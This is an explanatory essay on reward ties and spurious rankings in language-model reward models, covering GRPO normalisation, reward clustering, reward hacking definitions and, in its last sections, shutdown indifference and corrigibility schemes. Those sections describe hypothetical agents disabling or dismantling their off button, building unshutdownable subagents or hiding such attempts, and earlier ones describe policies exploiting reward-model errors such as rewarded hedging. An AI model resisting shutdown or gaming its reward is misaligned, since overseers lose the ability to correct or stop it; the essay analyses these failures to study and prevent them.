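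A deeper assumption is that answers have a limited number of value levels. Viswanathan and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that people can perceive only limited differences between responses. But limited perception doesn't imply that options fall into levels, as Luce's coffee example shows.

If quality varies continuously instead, two different answers almost never have exactly the same quality. There would then be no equal pairs on which to measure specificity, and accuracy would be the same as discriminative ability. The assumption of a few levels suits short factual questions like those in Ties, where an answer is usually right or wrong, but it is harder to defend for essays or advice. Two essays that annotators call equally good may differ slightly in quality, so a reward model that scores one a little higher might be responding to a real difference. Measuring specificity on such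 answers would require deciding which differences are too small to matter, both in quality and in reward.

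## What happens when a policy is trained on spurious rankings, and does rounding the scores help?

Spurious rankings can do much more harm when a policy is trained on the scores than when a developer only uses the scores to pick a good answer, because training can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in how often the policy gives each answer. The size of this effect depends mainly on how strongly training penalises departures from the reference policy and whether it rescales the rewards.

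### Small differences in reward, large differences in probability

As shown earlier, the best policy under a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by exp(d/β), where d is their reward difference and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores one 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the odds shift towards that answer by a factor of e², or about 7. With β at 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a factor of more than 10⁴³ for β = 0.001, which it describes as a common value.

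These figures assume the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref). Some methods instead penalise the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy then gives each answer a probability of βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. The table compares the two penalties for a prompt with two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference policy.

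| β | Odds after a reward difference of 0.1, usual penalty | Same, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The forward penalty leads to far less skew at low β, but it still makes one of two equally good answers 20 or 200 times as likely as the other. Both columns describe a perfectly trained policy. Real training usually stops well short of that, so the formulas are a more reliable guide to which answer training favors than to how much it favors it.

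*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the usual penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few of the many acceptable answers. It reasons from the penalty's formula that an answer gets zero probability only if the reference policy already gives it zero. That is true, but at odds of 22,000 to 1, a user would almost never see the less likely answer.

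### Dividing by the spread of the group

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a popular reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. It gives each response a training signal called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Because of the division, multiplying every reward in the group by a thousand does not change the advantages. The table shows the result for five groups of four responses.

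| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 7.00, 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 7.0, 7.1 | −1.02, −0.98, 0.98, 1.02 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

The rewards in the second group span only 0.03, yet they produce the same training signal as rewards that span 6. Exact ties produce no signal at all. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

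In the fourth group, the difference of 0.1 between the two good answers hardly affects their advantages, because most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between good and bad answers. Spurious rankings should therefore matter more as training goes on and more groups contain only good answers.

Dividing rewards by a standard deviation s has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by s, because a policy that maximises (average reward)/s − β × KL also maximises average reward − βs × KL. In the second group s is 0.011, so a β of 0.05 acts like a β of about 0.0006. If we treat s as fixed and assume the usual KL penalty, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the best policy's odds by a factor of about 60 million, compared with 1.2 without the division.

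GRPO limits how much a single update can change the policy, so a shift of this size would need many updates in the same direction. The updates add up if the reward model always favours the same irrelevant feature, but largely cancel if it favours a different one each time. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that the policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors on equally good answers, so those errors aren't just noise.

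Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, suspect that GRPO's division contributed to a failure in their experiments. They used GRPO to train a reward model that writes a critique of a response and then scores it. In one version, the model received a larger reward the further it scored the preferred response above the rejected one. The spread of the scores kept growing until training collapsed. Other versions also used GRPO but rewarded the model only for getting the order right, and these trained successfully. The division alone therefore can't explain the collapse, although it may have made it worse.

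### Ties don't guarantee variety

Exact ties remove spurious reward differences, which are one cause of narrowing in a policy's output, but they can't correct a reference policy that already favors one answer over an equally good one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this holds at any β, because equal rewards leave the relative odds of the two answers unchanged. In one of their simulations, an answer that started 15 times as likely as an equally correct one stayed 15 times as likely. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already argued that the penalty transfers the reference policy's bias to the trained policy, and that in some cases the trained policy ignores a minority's preferences entirely.

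The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose gives equally good answers unequal rewards on purpose. It treats every answer with a reward above some threshold as good and picks the one, z, that is most likely under the reference policy. Every good answer y then gets a reward of

r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

The bonus for rare answers exactly cancels the reference policy's bias, so the best policy gives all good answers equally often. The method also discards differences between the original scores above the threshold, spurious or not. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method improved quality and variety when they trained language models and chemical language models.

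*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. Without a penalty, probabilities then become proportional to rewards, so an answer with a reward of 1.1 becomes 1.1 times as likely as one with a reward of 1. This would keep small spurious differences small, but it requires rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. Adding 10 to every score would change the ratio to about 1.01.

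### A preference for typical text

Annotators may also share the reference policy's bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They model the learned reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x),

plus noise, where α measures the preference for typical text. To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and measured how likely each response was under two base models, meaning language models before any preference training. Likelier responses tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each give or take 0.07.

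With this reward, the best policy is proportional to π_ref^γ × exp(r_true/β), where γ = 1 + α/β. Among answers with equal true rewards, only π_ref^γ varies, so the preference for typical text breaks the tie. If α and β are both 0.05, γ is 2, and odds of 3 to 1 between two such answers under the reference policy become 9 to 1. The policy could therefore narrow even if the reward model reproduced the annotators' preferences perfectly.

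The measured values of α don't fit directly into this formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. As a rough estimate, if two responses differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, an α of 0.57 gives a reward difference of 0.057, which at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds by about three.

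Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Typical text may be clearer or more relevant, in which case annotators were right to find it more helpful, so some of the measured preference for typical text may reflect real differences.

Trained models often fail to vary their answers when several are equally acceptable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for a uniform choice between options, and more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the log-odds between options exceeded 14, or more than a million to one. A reward difference of 0.14 at β = 0.01 would be enough to produce log-odds of 14, but the experiments link the failure to post-training in general and don't isolate the effect of spurious rewards.

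Preference training is a plausible cause of the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which DPO reduced variety, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, preserved it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can move variety towards its target whether it starts too low or too high.

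### Grouping similar scores

If most small differences between scores are spurious, a developer could round them away before training the policy. Suppose there are two levels of quality whose average scores are four standard deviations of noise apart. Viswanathan and colleagues' formulas show that a single cut-off halfway between the levels gives both a discriminative ability and a specificity (the chance that two equally good answers tie) of about 95.5 per cent. If the original scores are kept and close scores are treated as ties, the best tolerance gives an average of only 89 per cent across the two measures. But a cut-off through the middle of a level separates half of all equal pairs in that level by a full point.

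Nobody knows where the levels lie for a real prompt, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the scores. Their method, reward clustering, has four steps:

1. It scores each response in a batch four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2 per cent of the network's units, and uses the variation to estimate each score's standard deviation.
2. For each pair, it calculates the probability that the two scores lie within a distance Δ of each other. If the scores differ by m and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, this is Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²).
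3. It starts with every response in its own group and merges the most similar groups, provided that every pair in the merged group has a probability above a cut-off p*.
4. It ranks the groups by average score and uses the ranks (whole numbers) as rewards.

Viswanathan and colleagues used 13 handwritten prompts to help choose Δ and p*, which they set to 10 and 0.8 for Skywork V1. The table applies these settings to seven of the model's scores for "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", assuming that each score has a standard deviation of 1. Two scores can then share a group if they differ by less than about 8.8.

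| Answer | Won a title in 2019? | Original score | Reward after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 1 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 1 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | 1 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 0 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 0 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | 0 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | 0 |

Grouping ties Strýcová with Hsieh, the women's doubles champions, and Cabal with Farah, the men's champions. But it also ties Cabal and Farah with two players who won nothing that year. Five of the eleven pairs of equally correct answers now tie, up from none, but the right answer beats the wrong one in six of ten pairs, down from nine.

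### The same two answers in a different batch

Whether two responses tie can depend on the other responses in the batch. Suppose two responses score 0 and 6, with the same settings and standard deviations as before. On their own, they form one group and tie. If the batch also contains a response that scores 10, the method merges 6 and 10 first because they are closer. The response that scores 0 isn't added to that group because it is too far from 10, so it ranks a full point below the response that scores 6.

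As with Luce's cups of coffee, no grouping of these scores can satisfy the tolerance for every pair. Under GRPO, grouping can also enlarge a difference it was meant to remove. With the original scores of 0, 6 and 10, the advantages of the first two responses differ by 1.5. Grouping the 6 with the 10 raises that difference to 2.1.

Counterintuitively, the method is also less likely to merge two scores when they are noisier, because noise makes them less likely to lie within Δ of each other. With Skywork V1's settings, if each score had a standard deviation above 5.5, the method would rank two responses even if their scores were almost identical. Viswanathan and colleagues found that varying the number of dropout passes from 3 to 12 made almost no difference to Skywork V1's results. This suggests that the fixed distance Δ may account for most of the method's effect, but they don't report results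 without dropout.

### What grouping costs

Viswanathan and colleagues applied reward clustering to four reward models on the Ties prompts from RewardBench 2. Each cell in the table shows the result before and after clustering.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | RewardBench 2 Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.4 → 56.7 |
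| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The average of discriminative ability and specificity rose for all four models, but every Ties score fell. A prompt fails the Ties accuracy test if any wrong answer shares a group with a right one. GRM passed this test on 83 per cent of prompts before grouping and 35 per cent after. The average gives both kinds of error the same weight, so whether grouping is worthwhile depends on how often the policy's responses are equally good.

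The gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. Its specificity is 52.5 per cent in the main results but 43.6 per cent for the default setting in an appendix that varies the number of dropout passes. If the lower figure is right, grouping made hardly any difference.

### A policy that learned to say "possibly"

To test whether grouping improves the policy itself, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known irrelevant preference. They sampled responses to prompts with precise, checkable instructions. In 80 or 90 per cent of the training pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both responses were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" while the other was more confident.

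When 20 per cent of the pairs rewarded hedging, the policy trained on the original scores first improved at following instructions and then got worse, while hedging more and more. By step 112, it was adding "possibly" to one clause after another in its answer to a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. The policy trained on grouped scores hedged less, kept its accuracy, and gave the same answer to the riddle at steps 64 and 112. When only 10 per cent of pairs rewarded hedging, training on the original scores did less damage. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well at 10 per cent but failed badly at 20 per cent.

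The reward model in this experiment learned to prefer hedging because, in its training data, the hedged response always won when two responses were equally correct. Choosing the winners of those pairs at random, as in tie training, would have removed that preference from the data. Grouping works on a finished reward model and needs no new data, but the experiment doesn't compare the two remedies.

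### Training with real reward models

The same researchers then used the four real reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from datasets of mathematics problems and precise instructions, and half from real conversations. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, two values of β and three runs per setting. They tested the policies on MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (instruction following), which gave 24 comparisons between original and grouped scores. Policies trained on grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and Viswanathan and colleagues report no significant change in the other 14.

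The table shows the average accuracy on MATH, with the standard deviation across runs where it exceeded 10 points. The model scored 47.2 per cent before this training.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, original | β = 0.01, grouped | β = 0.05, original | β = 0.05, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 (± 28.3) |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
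| ArmoRM | 19.1 (± 27.0) | 38.0 | 20.8 (± 16.8) | 45.1 |

Grouping helped most where training on the original scores had made the policy much worse. Even with grouping, ArmoRM's policies stayed below the starting score of 47.2, so grouping limited the damage but did not make ArmoRM's rewards useful for mathematics. For GRM, strengthening the penalty by raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 helped more than grouping. With the original scores, the higher β increased accuracy from 39.5 to 48.5 per cent, while grouping at β = 0.01 reached 45.9 per cent.

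Skywork V2's average of 33.4 per cent includes a failed run, in which the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The standard deviation of 28.3 is consistent with two runs near 50 per cent and one near 1, and is so large that an 18-point fall in the average doesn't count as significant. Some policies trained on the original scores failed in the same way, so grouping isn't the only cause, but three runs are too few to show whether it makes such failures more or less likely.

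Grouping might also help partly by slowing training down. When all eight responses to a prompt fall into one group, the policy gets no reward signal from that prompt and stays closer to where it started, which is an advantage if the reward model is bad. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that slower learning could lower a policy's peak performance. Comparing policies that had moved equally far from the reference policy would help separate the effect of slower learning from the benefit of removing spurious rankings. Grouping also made the GRPO runs take about 15 per cent longer.

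### Rewards that start out discrete

Some rewards are discrete from the start. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. All correct responses then tie exactly, whatever their length or style, and the same two responses get the same rewards in any batch. If every response in a group is correct, the policy learns nothing from their rewards under GRPO. The drawback is that a clear solution also ties with a muddled one that has the same final answer.

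Rubric scores allow finer distinctions on tasks without a simple check. Song and colleagues have a language model rate each response from 0 to 10, using a rubric with five bands from critical failure to excellent. The score can be a decimal, such as 7.5, but the 32-billion-parameter version of their model still gave both responses the same score in 8.2 per cent of pairs on four benchmarks.

They treat these ties as a sign that the model needs to discriminate better, and their training discourages ties. In the main version, a score for the preferred response earns +1 if it exceeds the rejected response's average score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise, including when the two are equal. They also removed pairs in which annotators had at most a slight preference, so the training data contained few pairs for which a tie might have been right.

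To reduce ties further, Song and colleagues scored each response several times and averaged the scores. The last column of the table shows how averaging would affect two equally good responses that each get a 7 half the time and an 8 half the time.

| Scores averaged | Tie rate | Benchmark accuracy | Chance that the two equal responses tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 77.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79.6% | 37.5% |
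| 8 | 0.47% | 81.4% | 19.6% |

Breaking ties accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. Song and colleagues count a tie as half right, so breaking one correctly adds the other half. On the RM-Bench benchmark, averaging eight scores reduced the tie rate by 4.8 percentage points, which could have raised accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong rankings.

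### Is a tied score a defect?

A tie is a mistake only when one response is better than the other. Every pair in Song and colleagues' benchmarks has a preferred response, so every tie in their tests counts as a mistake. They suggest that the 0.47 per cent of ties left after averaging are probably ambiguous cases, but they don't test whether ties are more common between equally good responses. A fair test would report the tie rate separately for equal and unequal pairs from the same kind of task.

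Their policy experiments give some support to finer scores. Training Qwen2.5-7B, another small language model, on single scores raised its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, from 47.9 to 54.0 per cent, and training it on the average of four scores raised it to 56.6 per cent. But these questions have one right answer, so the experiments don't test the effect of finer scores when many answers are equally good.

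Averaging and grouping also correct different errors. Averaging reduces random variation in a judge's scores for the same response, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for hedging. When Viswanathan and colleagues averaged four dropout scores instead of grouping them, specificity didn't rise for any of the four reward models, and GRM's fell from 41.4 to 32.0 per cent. Grouping can remove a consistent bias, but only if the bias is small compared with real differences in quality.

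A false tie usually harms a policy less than a consistent false ranking. The tie removes a useful signal from one group of sampled answers, and other groups may still supply it, whereas a consistent false ranking pushes the policy in the same direction in every group where it appears. The case for sorting answers into quality levels is therefore strongest on open-ended prompts, where most of the sampled answers may be about equally good. But the boundaries between levels are also hardest to draw on those prompts.

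## Can an agent be made indifferent between courses of action?

An agent acts many times, so its designer may be indifferent between whole courses of action, or policies, as well as between single answers. Giving two policies equal value is harder than giving two answers equal scores, because a policy's value is a sum of many rewards, and the same rewards help determine the values of other policies.

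### Policies that must tie

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can express through Markov rewards, which depend on the agent's current state and action but not on what it did earlier. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies. In the equal version, every acceptable policy must have exactly the same value, and every other policy must have a lower one. In the range version, the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each is within some distance of the best and beats every unacceptable policy.

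Suppose a canteen robot serves lunch and dinner every day, and each of its policies assigns fish or pasta to each meal. We write FP for fish at lunch and pasta at dinner, and name the other three policies the same way. The manager accepts FP and PF but doesn't want the same dish at both meals. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this task, in which an agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

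No Markov reward can express it. Between them, FP and PF serve each dish once at each meal, and so do FF and PP. The values must therefore satisfy

V(FP) + V(PF) = V(FF) + V(PP).

If FP and PF both had the highest value, v, then the values of FF and PP would add up to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both would equal v and all four policies would tie. The range version fails too, because if FP and PF each had a higher value than both FF and PP, the values of FP and PF would add up to more than those of FF and PP, but the two sums must be equal.

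Suppose the manager accepts any policy with at least one fish meal, so that only PP is unacceptable. The equal version is still impossible, since giving FF, FP and PF the same value would give PP that value too. A reward of 1 for each fish meal satisfies the range version, giving FF a value of 2 per day, FP and PF a value of 1, and PP a value of 0. But this reward ranks FF above FP, although the manager is indifferent between them. Rearranging the equation shows that V(FF) − V(FP) always equals V(PF) − V(PP), so any tolerance wide enough to count FF and FP as tied would also count the acceptable PF and the unacceptable PP as tied.

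Better data would not remove these spurious rankings, because they come from the form of the reward. A reward that depends on the previous dish would solve the original problem. The robot could earn 1 whenever it switches dishes, which ties FP with PF and puts both above FF and PP. Abel and colleagues set such rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with length. A reward model that scores a chatbot's whole response avoids this difficulty, because its input includes everything the policy has written. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) starts from a similar example and considers rewards made up of several numbers. In the canteen, one number could count fish meals and another pasta meals, and the manager could require at least one of each.

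Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state and takes each action, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A linear program then searches for a reward that ties the acceptable policies and ranks them above the others by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

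Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and clearly more under the range version than under the equal one. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were harder to express. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments but not by one reward that covers both, so a designer may need to know where the agent will work.

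### Simplifying a reward

A designer might instead start with a detailed reward and ignore some of its distinctions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call the resulting reward a simplification if it keeps every tie between policies, turns at least one strict ranking into a tie, and reverses no ranking. A simplification is trivial if it ties every policy.

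They give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The designer uses a proxy reward of 1 for each room, although the rooms are not equally important.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward, kitchen worth 2 | True reward, kitchen worth 3 | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
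| Attic and kitchen | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, the proxy is a simplification. If it is worth 3, cleaning only the kitchen is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy ranks them in the opposite order. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, because training on one reward could then lower the other.

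Skalse and colleagues conclude that a non-trivial simplification exists for any finite set of policies that all have different values. They state this for sets of two or more, but it fails for sets of two, because tying the only two policies makes the simplification trivial. The result requires at least three policies, and they can't all behave like mixtures of the same two.

Existing ties can rule out further simplification. Suppose fish is worth 2 more than pasta at lunch and 1 more at dinner, so the canteen robot's policies PP, PF, FP and FF have values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If fish is instead worth 1 more than pasta at both meals, the values become 0, 1, 1 and 2, which ties PF with FP without reversing the order of any two policies. This new reward has no non-trivial simplification. PF and FP stay tied only if the two bonuses for fish are equal, so creating another tie means setting both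 to zero, which ties all four policies.

In general, we can count the independent ways in which the policies' behaviour varies (two in the canteen, one for each meal) and subtract those along which existing ties fix the reward. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when at least two remain. Skalse and colleagues also analysed a two-state environment where each action determines the next state. Rewards could produce only 12 of the 24 strict orders of its four policies, and in each of those 12, exactly one pair of policies could be tied without tying all four.

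### Why random policies change the result

If the agent may also choose at random, no non-trivial simplifications remain. Suppose three options have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy assigns them 0, 0 and 1, which ties the worst two. The proxy doesn't reverse the ranking of any two single options. But an agent that picks the best option 40 per cent of the time and the worst 60 per cent of the time has an average true reward of 0.8 and an average proxy reward of 0.4. Always picking the middle option gives a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, so it ranks above the mixture under the true reward but below it under the proxy.

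The same thing happens with any two rewards that order policies differently. If the rewards have no reversals and neither is trivial, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Under each reward, every other policy is worth as much as some mixture of these two. If a policy's equivalent mixture differs between the proxy and the true reward, any mixture between those two mixtures is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which is a reversal. Without reversals, every policy must therefore have the same equivalent mixture under both rewards, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

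This argument requires policies that can pick the best or worst policy at random and then follow it throughout. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that make a new choice in each state, and show that it still holds when restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

Language models sample their responses, so the result applies to them. A spurious ranking of two equally good answers is therefore enough to make a reward model hackable. Suppose "red" and "green" are equally correct, with a true reward of 1, and "brown" is wrong, with a true reward of 0. A reward model gives them 1, 0.9 and 0. A policy that always answers "green" gets an average of 0.9 from the reward model, but one that answers "red" 95 per cent of the time and "brown" otherwise gets 0.95. Training could therefore replace a policy that is always right with one that is wrong 5 per cent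 of the time.

In this example the best policy under the reward model always answers "red", so the harm would be temporary. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts every reversal, including small ones and ones that training is unlikely to reach. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the true rewards differ by less than some threshold.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

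Most work on making agents indifferent concerns shutdown. An agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to run, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which adds a compensating term to the agent's utility function so that it values being shut down exactly as much as continuing to run. Nate Soares and colleagues developed the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible agent is one that is willing to let people correct it or turn it off.

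Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it continues and none if it is shut down, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press its off button. The agent could leave the button alone, disable it or press it, and none of these actions directly reduces its utility. The table shows the agent's expected utility for four sizes of the compensating term.

| Compensation for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
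|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 9.98 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10.1 | 10.02 | 10 | 10.1 |

Without compensation, the agent disables the button. With exactly 10 units of compensation, it has no reason to interfere. If the compensation is 0.1 too small, the agent again prefers to disable the button, and if it is 0.1 too large, the agent prefers to shut itself down. Any error in the compensation therefore breaks the tie, as it does with learned scores.

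A penalty for interfering makes the arrangement less fragile. If the penalty were 0.5 units in either direction, the agent would leave the button alone for any compensation between 7.5 and 10.6. Armstrong's proposal also sets the compensation to what the agent expects from continuing, so a mistaken forecast changes both sides of the comparison equally.

Even an exact tie doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a small side benefit can break it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that an agent might have another use for the resources in its off button. If taking the button apart were worth 10.01 units, an agent with a compensation of 10 would do it. The paper suggests setting the compensation equal to what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown, here 10.01. That restores the tie if someone is certain to press the button. But if the chance of a press is only 20 per cent,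 leaving the button alone is worth 10.002 on average, so the agent still gains by dismantling it.

Another objection is that the agent doesn't prepare for shutdown. With exact compensation, the agent expects 10 units no matter how likely the button press is, so it plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It wouldn't give up even 0.1 units to save its work in case of shutdown. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Armstrong showed that indifference to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to ignorance of it.

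An indifferent agent might also build other agents that nobody can shut down. *Human Control* (2023) gives an example, but also proves that utility indifference works under certain conditions. The agent's behaviour must leave people watchful and able to shut down both the agent and anything it builds. The agent must also assign some probability to every possible human instruction, and acting cautiously must not reduce its utility.

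*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about an agent with a compensating term and an additional penalty. It argues that such an agent would protect the reward function that makes it accept shutdown, and would pass the same behaviour on to its successors. This conclusion also depends on conditions, including physical safeguards and an original reward that gives the agent no explicit incentive to manipulate the shutdown button.

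Another approach gives the agent a reason to prefer shutdown instead of making it indifferent. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the agent knows that its estimate of utility may be wrong, so it can treat a person's wish to shut it down as evidence that continuing would be a mistake. It then prefers to accept shutdown, but only if it trusts the person's judgment enough.

### Training for a gap

Thornley proposes giving agents preferential gaps instead of ties. Here a trajectory is everything an agent does until it is shut down, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

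If an agent prefers one short trajectory to another but has no preference between either of them and a long one, its lack of preference must be a gap rather than indifference, as it was for the agent with the egg and the album.

Real agents can rarely choose a trajectory for certain, so they choose between lotteries that give each length some probability. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, an agent with these preferences will be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as maximising expected utility while treating the chance of each length as fixed. For lotteries over the same lengths, the agent adds up the expected utility for each length without multiplying by that length's probability. The table gives an example.

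| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Pay 1 to delay shutdown | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

An agent that maximises its expected score accepts a penalty to delay shutdown. A neutral agent leaves the button alone, because the penalty lowers its score whether shutdown comes early or late.

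However, two of the problems with utility indifference remain. If the neutral agent lost nothing by delaying shutdown, both options would have a sum of 14 and it would choose between them at random. If it could gain 0.01 from the parts of the off button whether shutdown came early or late, it would take the button apart. The gap protects against errors in comparing short trajectories with long ones, but not against side benefits available at every length.

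Readers also raised the problem of subagents in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, an online account of the 2026 research. According to the reply, these preferences alone don't stop an agent from creating others if that seems useful no matter when it is shut down. But exact copies would be neutral too, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to avoid an earlier shutdown by hiding its attempts, so people would probably notice them.

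### A reward for varying the length

Most reward functions teach an agent to pick the best trajectory every time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed one that teaches it to vary the length, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same small game many times in a row but can't tell which round it is in. For collecting a coin of value c in round i, it gets a reward of

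λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times it has already chosen a trajectory of this length, and k is the number of lengths available. The last factor divides the coin's value by m, the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of that length.

With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier in the fifth round is 1 if the agent has chosen each length twice. It is 0.81 if the agent has chosen the current length four times, and 1.23 if the agent has never chosen that length.

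A two-round example shows why this rewards random choice, assuming the agent always collects as much as it can. The first round has a multiplier of 1, and the second has a multiplier of 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice of length or 1.05 if it switches. An agent that remembered the first round would always switch. Without a memory, it must use the same probabilities in both rounds, and it is most likely to switch if it chooses each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

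The DReST experiments used simple agents in gridworlds, which are small grids of cells containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In the main example, the agent could collect a coin worth 2 in a short trajectory or one worth 3 in a long one. Agents trained on coin values alone pressed the button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the best available coin whether or not they pressed it. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents.

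The researchers also left out the division by m and varied one coin's value while keeping the other at 1. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so developers need only roughly equalise the rewards for different lengths. However, an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 chooses one length 89 per cent of the time.

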